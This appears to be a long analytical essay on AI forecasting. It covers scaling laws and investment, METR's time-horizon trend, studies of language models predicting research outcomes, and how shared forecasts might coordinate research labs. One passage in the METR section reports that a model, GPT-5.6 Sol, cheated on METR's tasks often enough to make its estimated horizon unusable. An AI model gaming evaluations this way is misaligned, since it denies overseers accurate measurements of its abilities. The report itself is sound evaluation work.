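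A lab can use a scaling law to decide whether a bigger training run is worth the money. Suppose it trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing and gets errors of 3.00, 2.67 and 2.38. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by 11 percent, so a run of 10,000 units should have an error of about 1.89. The lab can then compare that gain with the price of a run 100 times larger than any it has tried.

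OpenAI did something like this with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company accurately predicted the finished model's error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI made that prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run had started, so it can't have been the reason for starting the run. The case shows that at least one lab trusted its scaling laws, but it is weaker evidence of how they affected its budget.

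A scaling law, like the learning curves that Walden Rhines used to explain chip prices, relates progress to effort rather than time. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. With an exponent of 0.05, that growth lowers the error by roughly 7 to 9 percent a year, but only as long as somebody pays for the extra computing. Publishing the law could well change how much computing companies buy, though it presumably doesn't change the exponent.

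Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly cited scaling laws as a reason to keep investing in AI. In *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the scaling laws behind this had held over many orders of magnitude. He added that the value of intelligence rises so steeply that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. However, Altman needed investors to agree with him. His claim about economic value is the one they most need to be true, and it is not part of any scaling law.

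### METR's trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the curve that looks most like Moore's law. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. To measure task length, METR mostly pays skilled people to attempt each task and times them. It then fits the model's success rate against those times and finds the task length at which the fitted rate is 50 percent.

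The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an employee's ordinary work, which is messier and depends on knowing the organisation.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on which years one includes. The last two columns below extend each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and whose horizon METR estimated at 320 minutes.

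| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | June 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | December 2026 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | August 2026 |

It is hard to say which row was right, because the test has too few long tasks to measure current models reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Since May, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Then METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. According to The Decoder, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR trusted neither figure. At a doubling every 131 days, the gap between the two figures equals about 20 months of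 progress.

The clearest users of this curve are other forecasters and people who assess risks from AI. METR (2026) mentions in a February progress report that one of its researchers had published a model of how long it will be until AI research is almost fully automated. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments track time horizons, and suggest rethinking any plan based on slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. METR prioritizes measurements that help people judge the risks of autonomous AI.

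This is quite different from investors building to a schedule. Toolmakers could get a line width and a year from the 1992 chip roadmap, but a power company can't work out from a 40-hour time horizon how many megawatts to supply, or where. The time-horizon curve may still affect investment indirectly, by making people expect human-level AI sooner.

### Dates for human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary widely. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 as the date for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than a similar survey in 2022. When asked instead about the full automation of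 labour, the researchers gave a median answer of 2116.

Others expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the most advanced labs, put it one to four years away. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts repeatedly, the median expert predicted that AI's effects by 2040 would be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". This prediction did not include a date for AGI.

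Spending totals give no sign that distant dates for AGI have slowed investment. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* put Alphabet's commitments at about $900 billion in July, and by late October they had passed $1 trillion. Some well-known forecasters had moved their dates back in late 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, went from about 2027 to about 2030, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy called AGI a decade away. The five companies' capital spending was then on course to double in 2026. These forecasts didn't stop spending from growing, though it might have grown faster without them.

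Companies have good reason to give little weight to forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every task. A data centre can earn back its cost long before then by running coding assistants, so an executive could accept the surveyed researchers' date of 2047 and still order chips.

### What the RAND study adds

Sarma and colleagues argue that AI forecasts help shape what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. In their study, which was mostly drafted by language models under human direction, they present Moore's law as a model of a useful shared forecast, one that let firms, investors and governments plan together. They also warn that forecasters and labs share social circles, so their errors may be correlated.

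The argument is plausible, but the study does not demonstrate it. For chips, it relies on Moore's remark about a self-fulfilling prophecy and the roadmaps' use of his law as a baseline. For AI, it offers no case in which a forecast changed and investment followed. The chip record also supports a weaker comparison than the study makes, since firms moved to a new node every two years while the 1994 roadmap still projected one every three.

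The study argues more convincingly that spending is poor evidence for short timelines. The companies with the largest investments often make the boldest claims, so their forecasts and budgets reinforce each other. They may also spend because they fear a rival will succeed first. Yet the study later rates capital investment as a highly robust signal on a scale meant to reflect each signal's independence, which is hard to reconcile with its point about circularity.

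Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, also treat spending as a kind of forecast. They argue that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending, and they calculate how large a productivity boom would fit the investment projected through 2027. This is a reasonable way to find out what the firms' plans imply, but citing the estimated boom as a reason to invest would be circular, because the estimate is derived from the investment.

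Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters state how their timelines would change under different levels of investment. Readers could then at least see how much a predicted date depends on companies continuing to spend.

### Partners, rivals and contracts

The parts of an AI data centre are complementary investments. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. That infrastructure is only 5 percent of the total, but if the grid connection comes a year late, the other $7.8 billion of building and equipment sits idle. A shared schedule could therefore be worth a great deal.

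Van Nieuwerburgh projects that 183 gigawatts of US capacity will be finished by 2032, with about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. This projection is closer to a roadmap than any predicted date for AGI, because a maker of electrical transformers could plan around such numbers if it believed them.

For now, though, companies seem to coordinate mostly by contract. Nearly half of Meta's more than $800 billion in commitments is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* puts orders from OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, about half of the major cloud providers' backlog. A developer with a signed lease needs to be confident that the tenant will pay, but it doesn't need an opinion about AGI. Similarly, ASML needed its customers' money more than their forecasts.

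The contracts still depend on expectations, and increasingly on those of outside investors. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so more of the money has to come from lenders, landlords and investment funds. These investors may hold the assets for decades, and they can't see the labs' unpublished results. If public forecasts steer any investment, they are most likely to influence these investors, who have the least private information to weigh against the forecasts, but there is still little evidence that this happens.

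Other remarks also suggest a race among the leading companies. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst who calls the spending "a game of leapfrog", and Reuters' *AI Frenzy Reshaping US Economy* (2026) describes a "frantic drive not to be left behind". These remarks don't test whether forecasts steer investment, but Pichai's reasoning is what one would expect from a company that would invest under almost any forecast.

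*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. When the model is calibrated to company accounts and published deals, investment is about 50 percent above the level that would be best for society, and about three times that level if demand responds less to price. The paper assumes that firms are racing, so it estimates how much excess investment a race would produce but isn't evidence that one is happening.

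Investment in AI looks like a race among cloud companies and labs, whose contracts lead their suppliers to invest too. Scaling laws give the competitors some confidence that more computing will produce better models. METR's trend and the forecast dates for AGI probably matter more for raising money and for public policy than for deciding what to build.

Delays would help check this. If a utility postpones a grid connection and the cloud company puts off buying chips for that site, the two investments are complementary. If a rival's data centre is delayed by a year and the company keeps building at full speed, it is probably racing. The same firm could easily do both.

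Neither observation would isolate the effect of a published forecast. That requires a forecast that changes when AI has not, and METR has already provided two small examples. Its new task set cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, largely because METR measured many of the same models differently. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. A drop in the share prices of data-centre companies after the correction would have suggested that investors were relying on the curve. The correction was probably too small to have a detectable effect on prices, let alone on orders placed years ahead, but correcting a larger error in a better-known forecast would be a useful test.

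## How well can AI forecast which research will pay off?

A lab with two ideas but only enough computing time to test one has to guess which is better, and language models can now make that guess too. In some studies, a model predicts how an experiment will turn out, such as which of two training methods will score higher on a test. In others, it predicts what researchers will do, such as which topics they will write about or which papers they will cite.

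A published forecast can affect some of these targets much more than others. If a lab runs both methods in a fixed way, the forecast can hardly change which one scores higher, so the feedback strength is close to zero, though researchers who expect a method to win may spend longer tuning it. But a forecast could easily influence how many papers are written about that method next year, because that number depends on what researchers choose to work on.

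### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could pick the better of two ideas from AI conference papers, for example two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The better idea was the one that had won on more of the paper's benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that searched for related papers. This system chose correctly on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs, compared with about 52 percent for GPT-4.1 without the extra training.

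A model can get such questions right by remembering the published answer. To prevent this, the researchers made sure that at least one idea in every test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. They limited the search to papers from before that date and kept results out of the descriptions of the ideas. They also asked every question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and marked the answer wrong if the model's choice changed.

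That last rule makes the scores hard to compare with chance. A model that tossed a coin each time would score 25 percent, while one that made the same uninformed choice in both orders would score 50. Wen and colleagues say that the untrained models did no better than random guessing, but this is true only if those models were nearly always consistent. For example, a model that scored 52 percent and was consistent on 80 percent of pairs would have been right on 65 percent of those consistent pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

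The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing and had groups of five vote on 45 pairs. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would have given 27 correct answers. The sample was small, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each answer, so the system was compared with their quick judgement.

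Authors mostly publish new methods that beat older ones, so a model could also do well by picking the newer idea. But the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. The researchers had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81 percent on pairs where a shortcut gave the right answer and 69 percent where it didn't. Such shortcuts may explain some of its success, but probably not most of it.

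The most demanding test used unpublished ideas. In an earlier study, researchers had carried out 35 new ideas, about half of them written by a language model, spending about 103 hours on each. These gave Wen and colleagues 33 usable pairs, each matching a new idea with an existing method, and the system got 21 right. Someone choosing at random would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence by itself.

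A much smaller model can reach similar scores. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) got 77.1 percent right, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without special training. But the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the test did not measure whether the model could forecast later research from earlier research.

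The same team also tested the models on 705 pairs from other fields, including speech synthesis and the prediction of molecules' properties, with results from 2024 onwards. The trained model scored 46 percent on these, the same as GPT-5, and its best variant scored 49. Random guessing would score 25 percent under the same two-order rule, so these scores are well above chance, but much of the advantage from training was gone. One variant also learned to give poor reasons for its choices, often claiming that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

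### Fewer experiments, and explanations that don't help

An imperfect forecast can still save money if experiments are expensive. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used forecasts to guide an AI agent that proposes and runs its own experiments. The agent could propose many more experiments than it could run, so a second model predicted which were most promising. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning problems rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the second model could also run small pilot experiments. Both versions needed about 15 hours to match what the unguided agent achieved in 24.

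This is good evidence that forecasts of results are useful in practice, at least for problems that a computer can score within a day. Part of the larger gain came from the pilot experiments, which are a small piece of the research. The arrangement also doesn't show how the rejected candidates would have performed.

Research agents usually explain why they expect an experiment to work, and a reader might trust a forecast more if it comes with a good explanation. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations make forecasts more accurate. They recorded forecasts for 336 cases before looking at the outcomes. In one study, a model predicted how a planned change would affect a program that detects toxic chemicals. It made each forecast twice, sometimes with an explanation of the change and sometimes without.

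| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two forecasts | 0.0100 | 0.0036 |
| Average error | 0.0206 | 0.0204 |

The explanations made the forecasts agree much more closely but hardly changed their accuracy. When a second model repeated the test, its average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202 with the explanations. The method could detect a useful explanation, since one that the researchers wrote about a mechanism they already understood did reduce the error. Agreement among several AI forecasts, even when each comes with a plausible reason, is therefore not in itself a sign that they are right. In another of the studies, only about half of the forecasters' 80 percent ranges contained the outcome.

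### Whether and when an advance will come

A funder may care more about whether and when anyone will solve a problem than about which of two methods is better. The answer depends partly on nature and partly on how many people try. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight fields, from biology to AI. The researchers tested six models, each on advances that appeared after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 was the best at identifying how researchers would make an advance, but it did poorly on the other questions.

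| Question | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches will lead to the advance? | 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Will anyone show this result by a given date? | 49% correct | 57% by always answering no |
| What method would solve the problem? | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real method |
| When will the advance appear? | 9.5 months too late on average | |

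The multiple-choice question is the easiest because the real approach is among the answers and the models don't have to predict whether anyone will succeed. When the models had to propose their own methods, the proposals were often workable but seldom close to what researchers later did. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the proposals' specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, while their similarity to the real methods rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

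Models scored very poorly on the yes-or-no questions, which were unusually narrow. One asked whether a study would show that drugs acting on opioid receptors in a particular way strengthen pain relief in mice without certain side effects. The researchers also made false findings by altering real ones. A model could have a good sense of what is feasible in a field and still fail to tell a real finding from a slightly altered one.

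The predicted dates look late partly because of how the researchers chose the events. Suppose a model predicts 2027 for ten advances, of which five arrive in 2025 and five in 2029. Its forecasts are right on average, but a benchmark that ends in March 2026 includes only the first five, for which the forecasts are two years late. Wu and colleagues also found that always guessing the average date of the events would beat every model, but that comparison is unfair because nobody could have known the average in advance. Models may well be too cautious about dates, but these figures probably exaggerate the problem.

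Given the same background material on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5 percent correctly. The researchers told participants to skip anything they recognised, though some may have half-remembered a result. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the newer GPT-5.4 did no better on the yes-or-no questions in the full benchmark.

### What researchers will write and cite

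Forecasts about the scientific literature are convenient to test because new papers show whether they were right. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, along with the papers they drew on and their authors' earlier work. Systems learned from the first year and made predictions about the second. To avoid leaking later information, the researchers gave each author's publication and citation counts as they stood when the paper came out.

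The next table compares a simple method with the best system for five of the seven tasks. In the first three rows, a perfect ranking scores 1.

| What to predict | Simple method | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| A paper's co-authors | 0.40, from past co-authorship | 0.49 |
| The earlier papers it will build on | 0.10, from what its authors cited before | 0.15 |
| Which papers others will cite together with it | 0.30, from similarity to its references | 0.38 |
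| Citations in its first year (correlation) | 0.36, from the citation records of its authors and references | 0.44 |
| Change in a topic's share of papers (variation explained) | 15%, by extending the past trend | 17% |

The best system for the first four tasks was an AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own prediction methods. It did modestly better than the simple rules. For topics, the researchers tried only simple methods. The best one added up how often each topic's authors had been cited, and it explained 17 percent of the variation in which topics grew or shrank. It would give a policymaker only a little help in predicting next year's important topics.

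In another task, models had to write the title and abstract of a future paper from a list of the main works it would cite. A second model rated how closely each attempt matched the real paper, from 1 to 10. GPT-5 scored 5.6, and 5.9 when it could search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the cited works as the answer scored 4.3. Even the 5.9 overstates how well the model can forecast, because a real forecaster wouldn't have the future paper's reference list.

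Broad predictions also make scores on such tasks hard to interpret. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models propose up to five ideas from a field's past papers and checked whether later papers matched them. The small Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1 but also made broader forecasts, and the researchers could not tell how much the breadth had helped. A prediction that someone will improve reasoning in language models will nearly always match a later paper, but it is too vague for a lab to plan an experiment around.

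### Why a model can learn to predict the crowd

In March 2026, Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write proposals that resemble later papers, and reported the results in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*. They gave a model a research question and up to five earlier papers, and the model wrote a proposal. A program then found the ten most similar papers from 2025, a language model rated how well each one matched, and the highest rating became the proposal's score. Training on examples built from 2024 papers raised the overall score of the largest model they tested from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100.

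The research question came from a real 2025 paper, with the paper's main ideas removed. Before training, the model scored 62.6 when given only the question and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers. Much of the score therefore depended on the question, which hinted at what researchers would soon be asking.

Graduate students who had reviewed conference papers compared 60 of the model's proposals with plans reconstructed from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the reconstructed plan 25 times, with ten ties. A coding agent also carried out two high-scoring proposals, one of which improved a model's accuracy on a mathematics test by about 4 percent. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours mainstream and incremental directions, and that it can give a low score to a strong, original proposal if nobody publishes anything like it.

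When a model is scored on whether later papers match its proposals, the score depends on an idea's popularity as well as its quality. Suppose 20 labs will try idea A this year, each with a 10 percent chance of a publishable result, and two labs will try idea B, each with a 20 percent chance. If the labs succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one paper is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, for A and 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, for B. To maximize its score, the model should propose A, although a lab would be twice as likely to succeed with B.

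Training on experts' opinions has a similar effect. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model trained on these ratings predicted them up to 27 percent better than leading models did. That makes it useful for predicting what scientists will approve of, which may differ from what will work.

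The scores could also rise if researchers began to follow the forecasts. Suppose a model recommends a poor idea, C, that two labs were going to try anyway, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that a paper on C appears would be about 10 percent. If 20 more labs try it because of the recommendation, that chance rises to 68 percent. The model would look much more accurate, although C is as poor an idea as before and 20 labs have given up other work for it. If the model had instead forecast the chance that any one lab's experiment on C would succeed, the right answer would still be 5 percent.

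Retraining could strengthen the effect, because the next model would learn from papers that the last one had encouraged. Ajith and colleagues simulated an extreme case with no human researchers. They had models invent a year of AI papers and added each day's output to the literature that the next day's papers drew on. The invented papers were less varied than real ones, and they became less novel over the year, mainly because they grew more similar to earlier invented papers.

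Some researchers may already be following AI suggestions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that scientists exploring new directions often ask it what to investigate. If they act on the answers, the newest papers are no longer a fully independent test of a model's forecasts. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

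### Knowing which questions matter

A benchmark win or a matching paper doesn't show that the research was worth doing, so a forecaster also needs to judge which questions are important. Tests of this ability give mixed results.

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tests models on its staff's work, including planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye) reported that the leading models scored 65 percent on average against Epoch's standards. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings. Neither evaluation tested forecasting, but a model that struggles to identify its own key findings is unlikely to be good at predicting which future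 findings will matter.

Models have a similar weakness when they choose their own experiments. *rTaste* (2026) asked them to propose small, cheap experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the experiments were sound, but most also tested or extended the paper in ways that many researchers would have thought of, and few opened a new direction. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the published technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

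In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) held models to a high standard, the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Many human researchers would fail that test too. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own experimental research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If that is right, results from early 2026 may already understate what models can do.

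### Forecasts made public before the research

As of late 2026, the best evidence of forecasting skill is for AI methods that a computer can score. Trained models can pick the better of two such methods more often than chance, and this kind of judgement helps agents make better use of their experiments. The evidence is much weaker for other sciences, where results take longer and cost more. Most of the published scores also come from models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are better evidence of which targets are hard to predict than of how well today's best systems would do.

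The time horizons are also short. Wang and colleagues looked one year ahead, as did Ajith and colleagues, while the chip roadmaps covered 15 years. A method that wins on this year's benchmarks may be forgotten in three years, and none of these studies followed an idea long enough to show whether it lasted.

Above all, these forecasts were private. Most of the studies tested models on finished research with the answers hidden. Ning and colleagues recorded their forecasts in advance but didn't publish them for other labs to act on. Keeping forecasts private makes sense when measuring skill, but the scores don't measure how accurate the same forecasts would be if thousands of researchers had read them first.

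CUSP comes closest to measuring this feedback with its "Time Capsule", which asks models about events that have not yet happened. One question asked when an AI system would reach 83 percent on a computer-use test, given that the best score in April 2026 was 79.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in May, earlier than any model had predicted. But Wu and colleagues use these questions to study the models' confidence and agreement, not whether anyone changes their plans after seeing the answers. It is therefore unknown how strongly AI forecasts influence the research they predict, even on the topics where models have made the most predictions.

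## Would AI-generated forecasts coordinate research labs, for better or worse?

The chip roadmap worked because it gave toolmakers reason to believe their customers were planning for the same year they were. A forecast of promising research would have to give labs a similar reason to coordinate. Whether it could depends more on what the labs need from one another than on how good the forecast is.

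### Where AI labs differ from chipmakers

| Condition | Chipmakers in the 1990s | AI labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary suppliers | Each new process needed machines, masks and chemicals from many firms at once | Data centres need chips and power at the same time, but a lab can test most research ideas alone |
| Shared yardstick | Feature size, memory per chip, cost per cm² | Many benchmarks, which soon become too easy |
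| Open publication | The SIA gave the roadmap away | Universities publish, while leading labs keep much of their best work secret |
| Funding tied to the document | SEMATECH and the SRC used it to decide what to fund | Each company sets its own budget, and public funders have their own priorities |
| Number of decision-makers | Dozens of chipmakers and suppliers | A handful of leading labs and thousands of university groups |
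| Legal permission | The 1984 Act reduced the risk of joint research | The same Act applies, but the leading labs have no consortium like SEMATECH |

The first row matters most. A lab that wants to try a new training method needs computing time and a few researchers, and it can go ahead whether or not anyone else tries the same thing. Chip design is one exception. A chip for a new kind of model takes years to develop and is worthless if labs have moved on by then, so a chip designer would value a believable forecast of what models will need. But toolmakers don't depend on most predictions about which idea will work.

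The lack of a lasting measure of progress is also a serious obstacle. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Nobody can plan backwards from a benchmark that will be obsolete in two years, as the roadmap's organisers could from a memory chip 15 years away.

The leading AI labs are also few enough to watch one another directly, like the eight chipmakers still at the leading edge when the ITRS was losing its sponsors. The most likely readers of a public research forecast are therefore university groups, start-ups and funders, which are too numerous to compare plans in private and know the least about the big labs' unpublished results.

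### What antitrust law would allow

US law would probably let AI labs write a joint research roadmap. The 1984 Act is not limited to chips, so labs that formed a research venture and notified the authorities could get the same protection as SEMATECH. A shared programme to test models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify.

An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, even if the labs made it for safety. The Act does not cover agreements that restrict how competitors market their products, and a court could see a joint delay as a way to limit supply. It can be hard to separate a research plan from a limit on output, because a roadmap item such as "nobody should train a model of this size before these tests exist" is partly both. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors,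 which left companies with less official advice.

Labs already cooperate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They have been slower to share facts about their own progress. Sarma and colleagues want labs to measure how much of their AI research is now done by AI, but expect individual labs to hesitate because they compete with each other and worry about regulators and their reputations. They suggest voluntary commitments across the industry, or information-sharing agreements arranged by government. If they are right about why labs hesitate, legal permission alone would not produce a consortium like SEMATECH for AI.

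Labs that never meet but all take advice from the same AI model raise a different legal question. The main US rule against collusion requires an agreement, and labs that consult the model separately have not made one. The nearest precedent is the Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to them. A model that learned from several labs' unpublished plans and then advised all of them might prompt a similar lawsuit, although choosing a research topic is very different from setting a price.

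### Ten labs and one forecast

Suppose ten labs each choose a research direction with a 30 percent chance of being right, and one lab on the right path is enough to solve the problem. If they choose independently, the field fails only when all ten are wrong. That happens about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰), so the field succeeds about 97 percent of the time. If all ten follow one forecast that is also right 30 percent of the time, they succeed or fail together, and the field succeeds only 30 percent of the time.

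Some problems need more than one lab, perhaps because some labs must collect data while others build instruments. If six labs must work on the right direction at once, too few will usually choose it independently. Labs that follow a shared forecast still succeed 30 percent of the time.

| Labs needed on the right direction | Success if all choose independently | Success if all follow one forecast |
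|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 30% |
| 2 | 85% | 30% |
| 3 | 62% | 30% |
| 4 | 35% | 30% |
| 5 | 15% | 30% |
| 6 | 5% | 30% |

If the forecast were better, and right 90 percent of the time, every lab would triple its own chance of being right by following it. But when only one lab needs to be right, the field would still do worse if all ten labs followed the forecast, with a 90 percent chance of success, than if they guessed independently, with a 97 percent chance. Each lab therefore has a good reason to follow the forecast, even though the field would do better if some didn't.

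Real labs are less independent than those in the example. Researchers read the same papers and apply to the same funders, so ten labs might amount to only four independent guesses. The field would then succeed 76 percent of the time if one lab on the right path is enough. A shared forecast would also reduce variety by less, because the labs' guesses already overlap. The example also leaves out speed, and several labs on the right path may get there sooner than one.

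### Public forecasts and private advice

Labs could end up making the same choice because they all read one published forecast, or because each lab privately asks one of a few AI models what to work on.

Suppose five of the ten labs ask one model and five ask another, each model is right 30 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The field now has two guesses instead of ten. When one lab is enough, the field succeeds 51 percent of the time. When six are needed, both models have to be right, which happens 9 percent of the time. With three models, advising four, three and three labs, the success rates are 66 and 22 percent. Two or three models therefore remove much of the variety and still bring labs together less reliably than a single forecast would. If the models learned from the same papers and share the same errors, the results are closer to those of a single forecast.

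Private advice has a further drawback when labs depend on one another. If a project needs six labs, a lab advised to work on it will commit only if it expects five others to join, and it learns little from private advice about what the others heard. Even if every lab uses the same model, the answers may differ because they depend on how people phrase the question and what background they supply. Assuming that the others received the same advice is therefore a weak basis for spending money.

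Publishing a forecast can also help labs avoid crowding into one research direction. Suppose a forecast gives direction A a 30 percent chance of being right and direction B 20 percent, and at most one of them is right. The labs that chose correctly split 100 points of credit equally. If all ten labs choose A, each can expect 3 points, while a lab that switches to B can expect 20. Labs have reason to keep switching until six are working on A and four on B, when each can expect 5. The chance that at least one lab is working on the right direction rises from 30 to 50 percent.

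A public forecast doesn't have to draw labs into the same topic, provided that they can see where others are working and gain less from a crowded topic. Neither condition is certain. Grant committees may prefer applicants who follow the forecast, which would reward crowding. When labs get advice privately, crowding is hard to see, because the tenth lab advised to work on topic A cannot tell that nine others have received the same advice.

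The largest AI companies can ask their own models, so the private route matters mainly for everyone else. Some researchers may tell a model less about their own ideas because they worry about whether it is safe to share unpublished work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the questions that followed about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and whether scientists can safely use the leading labs' tools on such work. If researchers share less, a model's advice will rest more on the public literature, which is the same for everybody, so their caution could make the advice they get more alike.

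### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The largest study of the question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and trained a language model to identify those that used AI. To measure breadth, they represented each paper's title and abstract as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest paper.

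By this measure, batches of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics scientists study, which is a broader claim than their measurement supports. They compared AI papers with other papers, rather than science with AI to science without it. The 310,957 AI papers made up 0.75 percent of the total, far too few to have narrowed natural science as a whole by nearly 5 percent. The result is better evidence of what might happen if such papers became the norm. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

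The study also mostly concerns a different use of AI. Its most common methods were tools for analysing data, such as programs that sort images or find patterns in measurements, and scientists were not using them to decide what to study. Hao and colleagues found that AI work was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, and that a topic's popularity and funding had almost nothing to do with it. That kind of narrowing would happen even if nobody made forecasts.

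The drop in mutual citation is more relevant because it could mean that groups are converging on a topic without noticing one another, as they might after private advice. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds". They also found that the most similar pairs of papers that did not cite each other were much more alike than the most similar pairs that did, which they take as a sign of overlapping work. This comparison is weak evidence because there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the closest match in a larger set tends to be closer by chance.

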